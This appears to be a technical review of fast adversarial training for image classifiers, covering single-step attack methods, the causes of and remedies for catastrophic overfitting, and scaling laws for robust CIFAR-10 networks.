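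The 284-fold reduction in training time comes from 20 times fewer epochs and 14 times less time per epoch. The main technique for reducing the number of epochs was a cyclic learning rate. The learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update, rises steadily from zero to a peak and then falls back to zero. However, the original runs continued after they reached 45%, so the schedule may not account for the full reduction in epochs. The epochs were shorter partly because of mixed precision, which uses 16-bit numbers for much of the arithmetic, and partly because the network was smaller and the code was different.

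Mixed precision may contribute little to faster training. On ImageNet, it cut FGSM training from 14.59 to 12.14 hours, or 17%, and Free training from 52.20 to 38.76 hours, or 26%. Starting with smaller images saved more. In the FGSM run, the first six epochs took 20 minutes each, the next six took 53 minutes each, and the last three, which were the only ones to use full-size images, took 96 minutes each. At 96 minutes per epoch, all 15 epochs would have taken 24 hours instead of about 12. At ε = 2/255, the 12-hour FGSM network had 43.4% robust accuracy and the Free network had 43.3%, but the Free network's clean accuracy was 3.5 points higher.

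Early stopping can recover some robustness from a failing run, but it does not replace a successful one. Wong and colleagues checked PGD accuracy on a small training batch and ended the run if that accuracy collapsed. For FGSM with a zero start, this cut training from 12.4 minutes to 7.9 and raised robust accuracy from 0% to 38.86%. However, clean accuracy was only 71.14% because training ended so early.

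### Reusing earlier perturbations

A random start is cheap but uninformed. PGD-2 amounts to FGSM from a start that an earlier attack step has already improved, at the cost of another pair of passes. Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training*, avoided that cost by starting from perturbations that training had already produced. They called the approach FGSM-PGI and tried three versions:

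- FGSM-BP starts from the previous batch's perturbations, although they belong to different pictures.
- FGSM-EP starts from the perturbation of the same picture in the previous epoch.
- FGSM-MEP combines the gradient directions for that picture from all earlier epochs.

FGSM-MEP keeps a starting perturbation η and a running total G of past gradient directions for every picture x. When the picture comes up again, the method calculates s, the sign of the gradient at x + η, and trains the network on the picture with the perturbation η + αs, limited to ε. It then replaces G with μG + s, where μ controls how quickly older directions lose influence, and moves η by α in the direction of G's sign for the next epoch.

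Jia and colleagues also added a penalty to the loss:

$$\lambda\,\big\|f(x+\delta_{\text{new}})-f(x+\delta_{\text{start}})\big\|_2^2.$$

A regularization term discourages the network's output from changing much between the starting perturbation and the new one, which makes the function smoother around each image. All three versions took 73 minutes to train on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18. At their best points in training, their robust accuracy under AutoAttack was 47.47% for FGSM-BP, 47.94% for FGSM-EP and 49.00% for FGSM-MEP, while clean accuracy fell from 83.15% for FGSM-BP to 81.72% for FGSM-MEP. A later controlled comparison, *FastAT Benchmark* (2026), likewise put FGSM-PGI's robust accuracy near 50%, with a third to half the training time of multi-step methods.

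Saving time this way takes more memory, as Jia and colleagues and a follow-up, *Improving Fast Adversarial Training with Prior-Guided Knowledge* (2023), both acknowledge. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 values, so storing one 32-bit perturbation for each of the 50,000 training pictures takes about 0.6 gigabytes. FGSM-MEP needs twice that because it stores both η and G. For a million pictures of 224 × 224 pixels, one set of perturbations would take about 600 gigabytes, far more than a graphics card holds. FGSM-BP avoids this problem by storing only one batch, but loses about 1.5 points of robust accuracy.

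### Estimating curvature without additional passes

When the loss curves, FGSM's full step can go past the peak and produce a weak training example. *SORA* (Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues, 2026) adjusts the step to the curvature, which is second-order information because it describes how the gradient changes. Calculating curvature directly would take far too much computation for a large network, so SORA estimates it from two gradients that training already provides.

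Let g be the gradient before the attack step, p its sign, and g′ the gradient after a step of size α in direction p. The ratio

$$r=\frac{p^{\top}g'}{\|g\|_1}$$

compares the slope of the loss after the step with the slope before it. If the loss is a quadratic function, its slope changes at a constant rate, so it reaches zero at a step of

$$\alpha^{*}=\frac{\alpha}{1-r}.$$

For example, if the slope halves over the step, r = 0.5 and the peak is twice as far away as the step reached. If the slope becomes equally steep in the opposite direction, r = −1, which means the attack has overshot the peak and the best step is half as long. If r is 1 or more, the loss is not levelling off, and SORA takes the largest step it allows.

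The attack computes the gradient g, and the backward pass that updates the weights also computes g′ if it continues one layer further, to the image. Since g′ is available only after the attack on that batch, SORA keeps a running average of r and uses it for the next batch. It replaces α in the formula with a constant of 0.02, limits α* to 2ε, and draws a random step between 0 and α* for each pixel value. This only roughly approximates the quadratic solution, but it requires the same two pairs of forward and backward passes as FGSM and almost no additional memory.

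Teymourian and colleagues tested SORA with the same settings on every dataset. The table gives results under AutoAttack at ε = 8/255 for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and PathMNIST, a set of medical tissue images. N-FGSM is a 2022 method that uses more random noise and doesn't limit the resulting perturbation to ε.

| Training method | Pairs of passes | CIFAR-10 clean | CIFAR-10 robust | PathMNIST clean | PathMNIST robust |
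|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, random start | 2 | 82.61% | 42.48% | 60.34% | 1.03% |
| N-FGSM | 2 | 79.05% | 43.95% | 74.86% | 1.90% |
| SORA | 2 | 79.90% | 43.83% | 84.88% | 35.54% |
| PGD-2 | 3 | 83.78% | 42.30% | 83.49% | 40.84% |
| PGD-10 | 11 | 79.37% | 46.15% | 77.62% | 50.70% |

On CIFAR-10, SORA was no more robust than N-FGSM. The loss was close enough to linear that SORA used its largest step almost throughout training, so it rarely needed to adapt the step. On PathMNIST, where the step kept changing, SORA stayed robust while the other two single-step methods in the table failed. Removing the adaptive step reduced SORA's PathMNIST accuracy under PGD-10 from 45.56% to 17.23%, while removing the random variation between pixel values lowered it by only 0.2 points.

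On such data, PGD-2 achieved 5.3 points more robust accuracy than SORA with one more pair of passes, and PGD-10 was 15 points better than SORA. Teymourian and colleagues accept that multi-step training may be preferable when computation is not a major concern. SORA also did worse than N-FGSM with a wide ResNet on Tiny ImageNet, a dataset of small photographs, scoring 14.31% against 16.58%.

The fixed settings matter because every trial run needed to tune a method adds to its total training time. Halving N-FGSM's step size raised its PathMNIST accuracy under PGD-10 from 18.84% to 37.08%, but lowered its CIFAR-10 accuracy from 48.73% to 39.84%. Someone who needs several runs to find the right step size could have used the same time to train with PGD.

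### Attacking less of the data

Trainers can also reduce computation by using a strong attack on fewer pictures. If they attack a share p of the data with K steps, training takes an average of pK + 1 pairs of forward and backward passes per picture, according to *Fast AdvProp* (2022). Attacking a quarter of the data with PGD-10 therefore takes 3.5 pairs per picture, compared with 11 for attacking all of it. *Fast AdvProp* reduces computation further by also using the attack gradients to update the weights, as Free training does.

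In *Scaling Adversarial Training via Data Selection*, Ye, Wang and Bhandare (2025) attacked a quarter of the pictures in each batch and trained on these together with clean versions of the whole batch. They favoured pictures with a small margin when choosing which to attack. The margin is the difference between the network's score for the correct class and its highest score for any other class. Pictures with a small margin are close to the decision boundary, where an attack is most likely to succeed. The table gives their CIFAR-10 results under PGD-40.

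| Pictures attacked | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89.27% | 11.55% |
| A random quarter | 71.28% | 30.23% |
| A quarter, favouring small margins | 79.32% | 40.25% |
| All | 78.73% | 38.02% |

Choosing by margin worked much better than choosing at random, but the evidence is weak. Training on attacked versions of all the pictures normally gives around 50% accuracy under PGD, so 38% is a poor baseline. The 11.55% for ordinary training is also suspiciously high, because Shafahi and colleagues measured 0% for such a network with only 20 attack steps. The test attack may have been too weak.

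The method also saved less time than the number of passes would suggest, which was an almost threefold reduction. Ye, Wang and Bhandare describe the measured reduction as nearly twofold, but their times fell from 255.62 minutes to 198.53 minutes, a saving of 22%.

Some pictures may be better left out of training. *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2026) ranked CIFAR-10 pictures by how often networks misclassified them during the first 90 epochs, then trained networks on small sets of half hard and half random pictures. Dropping the hard half after epoch 100 improved robustness and halved the computation in each remaining epoch. This doesn't necessarily conflict with favouring pictures with small margins, since a picture that the network gets confidently wrong is hard but far from the boundary. However, ranking the pictures also requires training, which reduces the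 computation saved unless the trainer can rank them during the same run.

*Ignition Phase* delays the attacks by replacing the first 10 to 30 of 100 adversarial epochs with ordinary ones. Based on its measured training speeds, this saves 8% to 25% of the training time. The saving can't be much larger because the remaining epochs still need the full PGD-20 attack.

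## Why does single-step adversarial training sometimes collapse?

Catastrophic overfitting can destroy a network's robustness in under a hundred batches, and the training log may show no sign of it. Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with plain FGSM, without a random start, at ε = 8/255. Within one epoch, the network's accuracy under PGD-10 on validation images fell from 45% to 0.5%, but the network still resisted FGSM, the attack used in training.

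Pan then repeated the training and saved the weights much more often. The drop took about 75 batches. Over one interval of 100 batches, accuracy under PGD-10 fell from 44% to 11%, while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. The FGSM and PGD-10 perturbations also went from pointing in similar directions to being perpendicular, with their cosine similarity falling from 0.82 to 0.

Testing with a weak multi-step attack would not have revealed the problem, because accuracy under PGD-3 rose to 86% during the collapse. This is due to gradient masking, which also keeps FGSM from finding harmful changes, so the network is in effect training on clean images.

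### Larger perturbations and longer training

A method that works in one setting may collapse at a larger ε or over a longer training run. In *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020) trained CIFAR-10 networks at every ε from 1/255 to 16/255. The random start that Wong and colleagues recommend raised the largest ε at which FGSM training worked from 6/255 to 9/255, but robust accuracy was 0% at 10/255. Free training and PGD-2 also collapsed, but at larger ε than plain FGSM.

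In *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training*, Li, Jana and colleagues (2020) tested longer training by running FGSM with a random start for a planned 100 epochs from each of 25 random seeds. Every run collapsed before epoch 70.

Results can also differ between similar experiments. On ImageNet at ε = 6/255, Andriushchenko and Flammarion saw FGSM collapse with a random start but not without one. In *Make Some Noise*, De Jorge, Bibi and colleagues (2022) found the reverse, reporting robust accuracy of 16.49% with a random start and 0.08% without one. Andriushchenko and Flammarion note that repeating ImageNet training with many seeds would take too much computation, so neither result shows how often each method fails.

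### Loss of local linearity

FGSM relies on the loss being close to linear, so that the gradient hardly changes within the box of allowed changes around an image. Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured how far this holds with a quantity they call gradient alignment:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\cos\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y),\;\nabla_x L(\theta,x+\eta,y)\big)\Big],\qquad \eta\sim\mathrm{Uniform}(-\varepsilon,\varepsilon).$$

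Gradient alignment is the average cosine similarity between the gradient at an image and the gradient at a random point in the box of allowed perturbations around it. When a ResNet-18 collapsed under FGSM training, gradient alignment fell from 0.95 to 0.05 within an epoch. Accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0%, while accuracy under FGSM rose from 43.5% to 86.7%.

A single filter can be enough to cause the collapse. Andriushchenko and Flammarion saw it in a network with one convolutional layer of four filters. One filter had become a variant of the Laplace filter, an edge detector that amplifies fine-grained noise. On a clean image, most of this filter's outputs were negative, so the next operation set them to zero. A little random noise made nearly half of them positive. Each output that becomes positive adds its own term to the gradient, so the noisy image had a very different gradient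 from the clean one. When they set this filter to zero, gradient alignment rose from 0.08 to 0.71, its level before the collapse. They could not find particular filters responsible in deep networks.

Linearity also explains why FGSM works at first. Random initial weights give high alignment, about 0.85 in the ResNet-18, so the attack works well until training makes the loss less linear.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion argue that a random start helps only by making perturbations shorter, since a linear approximation is more accurate over a shorter distance. For images with d values and a step of size α, they prove that the average length is at most

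$$\sqrt{d}\,\sqrt{-\frac{\alpha^3}{6\varepsilon}+\frac{\alpha^2}{2}+\frac{\varepsilon^2}{3}}.$$

At ε = 8/255 and the recommended α = 1.25ε, an FGSM perturbation with a random start is about as long as a plain FGSM perturbation with a step of 7/255. With early stopping, training with plain FGSM at that smaller step gave 45.35% robust accuracy, almost the same as the 45.60% with a random start. Plain FGSM with the full step of 8/255 gave 36.35%, also with early stopping.

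N-FGSM, developed by de Jorge and colleagues, is strong evidence against the claim about length. It adds noise of up to 2ε to each pixel value, then takes an FGSM step of size ε, and doesn't limit the total perturbation to ε. If the noise and the gradient's signs are unrelated, the perturbation is typically about 1.5 times as long as plain FGSM's, yet N-FGSM avoided collapse at values of ε where the ordinary random start failed. Taking a longer step without noise still gave 0% robust accuracy, so the noise itself matters.

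N-FGSM is consistent with the broader linearity explanation. De Jorge and colleagues found that the loss surface stayed smooth under N-FGSM, much as it did when they penalised misaligned gradients directly. However, experiments on a simple network in *Local Linearity and Double Descent in Catastrophic Overfitting* (2021) suggest that high local linearity may be enough to prevent collapse but isn't necessary, so some networks can lose it and stay robust.

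### Overfitting to a weak attack

*Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli, 2021) describes the collapse as overfitting to the weaker attack, FGSM, rather than to the training images. Accuracy under FGSM also rises on test images, which would not happen if the network had only memorised its training data.

Researchers found that after a collapse, small FGSM steps fooled the network more often than full ones. A new decision boundary had formed along the attack direction, so a small step could land in a misclassified region while the full step passed beyond it. They then trained networks with one step of DeepFool, an attack that estimates how far an image is from the boundary. These networks also collapsed, but without a new boundary along the attack direction. Instead, the attack's perturbations had become too short to work. In both cases,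 training no longer used effective adversarial examples.

After training collapses, FGSM can even correct the network's mistakes. In *Improving Fast Adversarial Training Paradigm*, Gui, Jiang and colleagues (2024) trained a ResNet-18 using FGSM with a random start, and training collapsed at epoch 91. After that, when FGSM perturbed training images that the network misclassified, the network classified most of them correctly.

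The timing in Pan's runs also suggests that the attack fails before the model loses robustness. The cosine similarity between the training attack and PGD fell from 0.79 to 0.32 over 200 to 300 batches, and PGD-10 accuracy dropped only afterward. Images near the decision boundary tended to lose robustness first. About 16% of the initially robust images lost robustness at least 100 batches before the median image did.

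Li and colleagues measured accuracy every ten batches and found that even a successful run with a random start had collapsed and then recovered within a few batches. This did not show up in measurements taken once per epoch. To test whether a stronger attack could reverse the collapse, they removed the random start and ran PGD training for a few batches whenever robustness dropped suddenly. The network collapsed several times but recovered each time.

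This is good evidence that an ineffective attack keeps the network collapsed, but it does not explain why FGSM training reaches weights that make the attack ineffective.

### Label information as a trigger

One possible reason is that the perturbation reveals the correct label. FGSM uses that label to calculate its gradient, so the pattern it adds to an image can carry information about the label. A network that learns to use this pattern can classify attacked training images correctly without becoming robust. *Investigating Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* proposed a version of this explanation in 2023, calling the information "self-information".

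*Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares the pattern to a backdoor trigger. In a backdoor attack, an attacker adds a pattern to some training images so that the trained network gives a chosen answer whenever the pattern appears. "Unlearnable" data is an even closer comparison. Its owner adds patterns that reveal the labels, so that a network learns the patterns instead of the images.

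Zhao and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 at ε = 16/255 by penalising the network when the FGSM perturbation for an image was too similar to the average perturbation for its class. A ResNet-18 trained with FGSM and a random start had 0% final robust accuracy under AutoAttack without the penalty and 14.76% with it. They conclude that the perturbations contain triggers specific to each class.

That conclusion is stronger than the evidence. A penalty that prevents collapse may work for some other reason, such as making the loss smoother. The perturbations' overall pattern also seems to be evidence against the conclusion, because they separated clearly by class before the collapse but overlapped afterwards. Zhao and colleagues reply that the trigger is only a small part of each perturbation.

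They also found unusually large weights in the collapsed networks, and penalizing those weights prevented collapse in all three runs. With a random start, final robust accuracy was 15.70%. An ordinary penalty on all large weights did not prevent collapse. The targeted penalty also helped networks learn from unlearnable images when the added patterns were weak, raising clean accuracy from 10.05% to 86.48% at a pattern size of 6/255. At 8/255 it reached only 46.57%, compared with 86.32% for adversarial training. Zhao and colleagues therefore regard catastrophic overfitting as a weak form of the same problem.

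The trigger explanation could also account for N-FGSM's success. In the same study, random noise raised clean accuracy on one kind of unlearnable data from 13.58% to 94.22%, apparently by obscuring the patterns. Strong noise might similarly disrupt the label information in FGSM perturbations.

*Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) reports that, after collapse, a network had almost completely lost the features that several classes share. This is consistent with the network relying on class-specific patterns, but the loss could be a result of the collapse rather than its cause.

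### Drift in the weights

Pan looks for the cause in how the weights move during training. Pan kept a running average of the weights, which moved 0.05% of the way towards the current weights after each batch. While the current weights lost their robustness, the averaged weights kept 44% to 46% accuracy under the PGD-10 attack.

To see what separates the two sets of weights, Pan tested networks at points along the straight line between them:

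$$w(t)=\bar{w}+t\,(w-\bar{w}),\qquad 0\le t\le 1.$$

Pan tested points along the line between the averaged and current weights for 12 pairs, six from before the collapse and six from after, recalculating the training attack at each point. The training objective stayed within 7.5% of its usual level along every line. For the pairs from after the collapse, PGD-10 accuracy fell by between 69% and 77% from the averaged weights to the current ones. Pan concludes that the loss does almost nothing to prevent movement in this direction, so random variation between batches can move the weights out of the robust region.

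The 7.5% figure may understate the change in the loss. Pan's training used label smoothing, which gives the wrong classes some of the target probability, so even perfect predictions have a substantial loss. If the smoothing spreads 0.4 of the probability evenly over the ten classes, the loss is 1.44 for perfect predictions and 2.30 for guessing. A 7.5% change in a loss of 1.8 would be about a sixth of that range. This is still much smaller than the drop in robustness, but it may be large enough to affect training.

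The damage was also spread across many weights. When Pan reset the most-changed parts of the network to their earlier values, PGD-10 accuracy rose only from 4.3% to 13.3%, compared with 40.9% before the collapse. One bad filter may therefore explain the collapse of a four-filter network but not of a ResNet-18. Most of the change was in later layers, whereas *Layer-Aware Analysis of Catastrophic Overfitting* (2024) found that earlier layers were distorted sooner and more severely. Both can be true, because a small change in an early layer can greatly affect the layers after it.

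To remedy collapse, Pan replaced the current weights with their running average when PGD-10 accuracy on the validation images fell more than eight points below its best. In healthy runs, accuracy never fell by more than 6.5 points, while in every collapse it fell by at least 9.6 points in the first bad epoch. Pan combined this rule with a training method that penalises differences between the network's outputs on clean and attacked images.

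With the reset rule, four runs on CIFAR-10 averaged 50.45% accuracy under AutoAttack. Without it, two of four runs collapsed and the average was 29.1%. But only one of the four runs with the rule needed a reset, so the rule rescued just one run in this comparison. Additional tests on that run support the rule. The run finished at 50.61% with the eight-point threshold and at 7.94% with a ten-point threshold, which delayed the reset by one epoch. Pan acknowledges that four runs without a collapse are compatible with a true failure rate as high as 53%.

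On CIFAR-100, the method reached 27.15% without triggering a reset, so the result comes entirely from the underlying training method. PGD training with averaged weights reached 26.90%, a small difference given that Pan tuned the penalties' strengths on each dataset. A CIFAR-10 run took 1.05 hours, compared with about two hours for PGD training and 0.7 to 0.8 hours for the strongest two-pass fast methods.

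The remedy does not work for plain FGSM, which reached 38.34% with resets, about the same as its averaged weights achieve without them. Pan attributes this to plain FGSM pushing the weights steadily in one direction, so that the average eventually follows. This explanation weakens the drift theory, because Pan measured the flat loss on plain FGSM, and a steady push suggests that the training objective drives the weights towards collapse.

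Li and colleagues did keep plain FGSM robust by temporarily switching to a stronger attack. They checked for collapse far more often than Pan, so the comparison isn't exact, but it suggests that moving the weights back isn't enough if training continues with the attack that caused the collapse.

### What the other remedies change

GradAlign, Andriushchenko and Flammarion's remedy, adds a penalty equal to one minus the gradient alignment. Reducing this penalty requires differentiating through the input gradient calculation to find how each weight affects that gradient, so training takes about three times as long as with plain FGSM. In their CIFAR-10 experiments, GradAlign prevented collapse even at ε = 32/255 and over 200 epochs.

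GradAlign has been less reliable in other experiments. When Zhao and colleagues trained with it at ε = 16/255, all three runs collapsed, and de Jorge and colleagues could not find settings that worked for a wide ResNet on SVHN at ε of 6/255 or more. The penalty strength GradAlign needs varies with ε, so searching for one that works can add to the training time.

N-FGSM needs about as much computation as plain FGSM. De Jorge and colleagues found that it matched or exceeded GradAlign's robustness in a third of the time. It can still need tuning. A wide ResNet on CIFAR-10 at ε = 16/255 needed noise of 4ε instead of the usual 2ε. *Efficient Local Linearity Regularization to Overcome Catastrophic Overfitting* (Abad Rocamora, Liu and colleagues, 2024) also found that N-FGSM could collapse at large ε or over long training runs.

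Their own method, ELLE, encourages linearity using only values of the loss. It picks two random points, x_a and x_b, in the box around an image and a third point on the line between them, x_c = (1 − β)x_a + βx_b. If the loss is linear, its value at x_c is the same weighted average of its values at the other two points. ELLE penalises the squared difference:

$$\big|L(x_c)-(1-\beta)L(x_a)-\beta L(x_b)\big|^2.$$

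ELLE avoids differentiating through a gradient and takes less than half the time of earlier linearity penalties. A variant, ELLE-A, applies the full penalty only when the difference being penalized becomes unusually large, then gradually reduces the penalty. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, robust accuracy under AutoAttack was 42.78% for ELLE, 44.32% for ELLE-A, 44.66% for GradAlign and 46.95% for PGD-10 training. The gap between ELLE and PGD-10 was wider at ε = 16/255, where ELLE had 18.28% and PGD-10 had 24.77%.

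ELLE also seems sensitive to the training setup. Pan lists ELLE's average CIFAR-10 result from *FastAT Benchmark* as 32.46%, with a standard deviation of 25 points, which suggests that at least one run collapsed.

LIET tries to remove label information from the perturbations so that a network can't use them as triggers. The paper that introduced it, *Mitigating Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training via Label Information Elimination*, reports that after a collapse, label information from one image's perturbation can transfer to other images. In the benchmark, LIET reached 49.99% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, slightly below Pan's newer method. Pan co-wrote both the LIET paper and the benchmark, so an independent comparison would be useful.

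Li and colleagues' remedy is to train using FGSM with a random start until a collapse begins. Every 20 batches, they measure accuracy under PGD on a validation batch. If accuracy has fallen by more than ten points, they train with PGD-10 for the next 20 batches. This allows a longer training run, which can end with a few epochs of PGD. The table gives results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 under PGD-50.

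| Training method | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM with random start, 30 epochs | 83.41% | 46.14% | 12 |
| FGSM with PGD after a detected collapse | 83.54% | 48.43% | 28 |
| The same, followed by PGD | 83.18% | 53.09% | 41 |
| PGD throughout | 83.43% | 51.74% | 166 |

The run that finished with PGD was more robust than the one that used PGD throughout, and it took a quarter of the time. Some of its advantage came from using ε = 4/255 for the first 70 epochs and 8/255 afterwards. Full PGD training with the same change in ε reached 52.14% robust accuracy. On a wide ResNet, finishing with PGD gave 55.13% in 238 minutes, while full PGD training gave 54.10% in 998 minutes. Using PGD only in the last few epochs accounts for most of the time saved, and by then the network already resists weak attacks and benefits most from a stronger one.

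## How much extra training does a smaller robust network need?

A small robust network can match a larger one if it trains on more images. If the larger network's size was well chosen, a network half that size needs a little over twice as many images, but below a certain size no amount of training is enough. These estimates come from a scaling law, a formula that predicts a network's loss from its size and the amount of training data. Bartoldson and colleagues fitted one to adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks in 2024, after 238 training runs.

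### A scaling law for adversarial training

CIFAR-10's own training set was too small for this, so the team produced up to 100 million more with each of several image generators. They trained eight wide ResNets, with 6 million to 316 million parameters, on 5 million to 100 million of these synthetic images and showed the network nearly every image only once. Training used PGD-10 at ε = 8/255. Their main formula is

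$$L=\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B'}{D^{\beta}}+E'.$$

Here N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images, and L is the TRADES loss on the test images. The first term is the loss due to the network's limited size, and the second is the loss due to limited data. E′ is the loss that remains however large N and D become. The fitted values are A = 6.69, α = 0.24 and β = 0.23, so doubling N or D cuts the corresponding term by about 15%.

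B′ and E′ depend on the quality of the synthetic images. Bartoldson and colleagues measured quality by the Fréchet inception distance, q, which is zero when generated images are statistically the same as real ones:

$$B'=9.89\,(1+q)^{-0.28},\qquad E'=0.48\,(1+q)^{0.16}.$$

Worse images raise the minimum loss and reduce the part of the loss that adding more images can remove. The generators ranged from q = 1.65 for the best to q = 35.54 for the worst.

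The training cost is close to

$$\text{FLOPs}\approx 7822\,ND.$$

A convolutional network applies each weight at many positions in the image, so one forward pass takes about 290 operations per parameter. Each training step takes as much computation as 27 forward passes, or about 7,830 operations per parameter for each image. For ordinary training of language models, the usual estimate is 6ND, which is 6 operations for each of the N parameters on each of the D training tokens.

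### Splitting a training budget

A fixed budget fixes the product ND at K = FLOPs/7822, so a larger network has to train on fewer images. Replacing D with K/N in the loss formula and setting the derivative with respect to N to zero gives

$$\frac{\alpha A}{N^{\alpha}}=\frac{\beta B'}{D^{\beta}}.$$

Since α and β are almost equal, the loss is lowest when the size term and the data term are about equal. Solving for the best size N\* and the best number of images D\* gives

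$$N^{*}=G\,K^{\beta/(\alpha+\beta)},\qquad D^{*}=\frac{1}{G}\,K^{\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)},\qquad G=\left(\frac{\alpha A}{\beta B'}\right)^{1/(\alpha+\beta)}.$$

Both exponents are close to 1/2, so with ten times the compute, network size and the amount of data should each roughly triple. When the generated images are poor, more of the budget should go into network size. When Bartoldson and colleagues read the best combinations directly off their training curves, the best network size grew as FLOPs to the power 0.56 for one of the better generators and 0.73 for the worst.

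The network that held the previous CIFAR-10 record had 267 million parameters and trained on about 100 million images, counting repeats. By the formula, the best use of the same budget is roughly 90 million parameters and 290 million images, so the record network was about three times too large for the amount of training it received.

### Exchanging size for training

A developer may want a network even smaller than N\*. Suppose it has ω_N times the best number of parameters and needs ω_D times the best number of images to reach the same loss. Bartoldson and colleagues set the two losses equal and solved for ω_D. Combined with the condition for the best split, their equation simplifies to

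$$\omega_D=\left[1-\frac{\beta}{\alpha}\left(\omega_N^{-\alpha}-1\right)\right]^{-1/\beta}.$$

Training compute changes by a factor of ω_N × ω_D. The table applies this formula to the rounded published constants and gives every figure relative to the best split.

| Network size | Training images | Training compute |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.35 | 1.41 |
| 2 | 0.55 | 1.10 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1/2 | 2.3 | 1.14 |
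| 1/4 | 7.9 | 2.0 |
| 1/8 | 67 | 8.4 |

Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that a network of half the best size needs about 10% more training compute, which corresponds to 2.2 times as many images. The rounded constants give a slightly higher estimate. Either way, the smaller network is attractive for anyone who will run it often, since each prediction needs about half the arithmetic.

The number of extra images needed rises quickly as the network shrinks. More images can at most reduce the data term to zero, so they can't compensate if the size term grows by more than the data term's original value. With these constants, the smallest network that extra images can compensate for is about a twentieth of the best size.

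Real networks probably reach the limit sooner. The smallest network had a higher loss than the formula predicts when it trained on large sets of good images. Bartoldson and colleagues therefore excluded networks under 100 million parameters from the fit if they had trained on more than 10 million good images. Including those runs barely changed the constants, but the estimates in the 1/4 and 1/8 rows are still likely to be optimistic. To get a network that small, pruning a larger one may be more practical.

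### Results on CIFAR-10

Bartoldson and colleagues tested the law by training a 79-million-parameter network with as much compute as the previous record took. They also trained a larger network on 500 million images, counting repeats, which took about seven times as much compute. The table gives robust accuracy under AutoAttack.

| Network | Parameters | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
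| Previous record, WRN-70-16 | 267 million | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| Same budget, WRN-82-8 | 79 million | 93.11% | 71.59% |
| Best run, WRN-94-16 | 366 million | 93.68% | 73.71% |

The 79-million-parameter network was slightly more robust than the previous record holder and needed less than a third of the arithmetic per prediction. Its success is a fairly demanding test of the law, because its size and amount of data lie in the range excluded from the fit. However, it also trained on 300 million different synthetic images instead of 50 million, so the better split may not explain the whole gain.

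Longer training can also make up for smaller size in vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and learn how the patches relate to one another. *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025) compared a base model with a larger one. After 2,000 epochs, the base model had 71.31% robust accuracy and the larger one had 72.17%. After 6,000 epochs, the base model had 72.52%. At the reported speeds, those 6,000 epochs took slightly less time than the larger model's 2,000, so the base model was more robust for about the same training time.

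Wu, Song and colleagues then trained the larger transformer for 10,000 epochs and reached 74.97%, the highest of these results. In April 2026, RobustBench, the main public leaderboard for robust image classifiers, did not list this network and ranked the 73.71% network first. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* also ranked the 73.71% network first in June 2026. Bunzel counted a different network on the leaderboard as the most robust, with 75.28% under AutoAttack. It is the 73.71% network with an added operation that filters its internal values. An attack adapted to this operation cut its robust accuracy to 73.10%, below the original network's.

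### The predicted ceiling

The scaling law also predicts how robust a network could become with unlimited parameters and images. If the synthetic images were perfect, the remaining loss would be 0.48. Bartoldson and colleagues convert loss to accuracy with a straight line fitted to their results:

$$\text{accuracy}=1.2575-0.7496\,L.$$

This gives a ceiling of about 90%. With images from their best generator, E′ is 0.56 and the same line gives about 84%.

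The exact ceiling is uncertain because the researchers extrapolated both the law and the line far beyond the networks they trained. An alternative formula, which they designed to handle poor images better, has a minimum loss of 0.52, which lowers the ceiling to about 87%. They also estimate that reaching human performance would take about 10³⁰ FLOPs, roughly 700 million times the compute of their best run.

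To find out why a ceiling might exist, the researchers looked at the 2,629 attacked test images that their best network got wrong. Three members of the team and GPT-4, an OpenAI model that can interpret images, tried to classify them. The people averaged about 64% accuracy, and GPT-4 reached 44%. Every person did at least 21 percentage points worse on the attacked images than on the clean originals.

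An image counted as valid if at least two of the four people classified it correctly, or if one did with high confidence. The other 727 images were invalid, apparently because the attack had changed them so much that their original labels no longer fit. For 39% of the invalid images, most of the people chose the same wrong class that the network predicted. Excluding the invalid images raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%.

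The three people never saw the other 7,371 attacked images. If they had classified all of them correctly, their average accuracy would be 90.46%, close to the predicted ceiling. This agreement is weak support for the ceiling, because the perfect score on those images is an assumption and three colleagues are a very small sample. The attack also targeted one particular network, so attacking another would produce different images and perhaps a different human score. The check does provide good evidence that some changes within ε = 8/255 can mislead people, so 100% robust accuracy is not a sensible target for this test.

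### How much robustness compute buys

A year earlier, Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, had also concluded that compute alone would not solve the problem. They trained 320 CIFAR-10 networks, varying the size, loss, number of attack steps, training length and use of synthetic data. They then took the best network at each level of compute and fitted a curve to the results:

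$$\text{robust accuracy (\%)}=50.86\times\text{FLOPs}^{0.01}.$$

Using ten times the compute multiplies robust accuracy by only about 1.02, which would raise 60% to about 61.4%. Carbon emissions grew almost in proportion to compute, with an exponent of 0.95.

These networks had at most a million synthetic images, so much of the additional compute went into larger networks, stronger attacks or repeated training on the same data. Bartoldson and colleagues' results suggest that splitting the compute better would not make the curve much steeper. Going from their 79-million-parameter network to their best run took about seven times the compute and raised robust accuracy from 71.59% to 73.71%, which corresponds to an exponent of about 0.015. A good split reduces the compute needed for a given level of robustness, but further gains still require much more compute.

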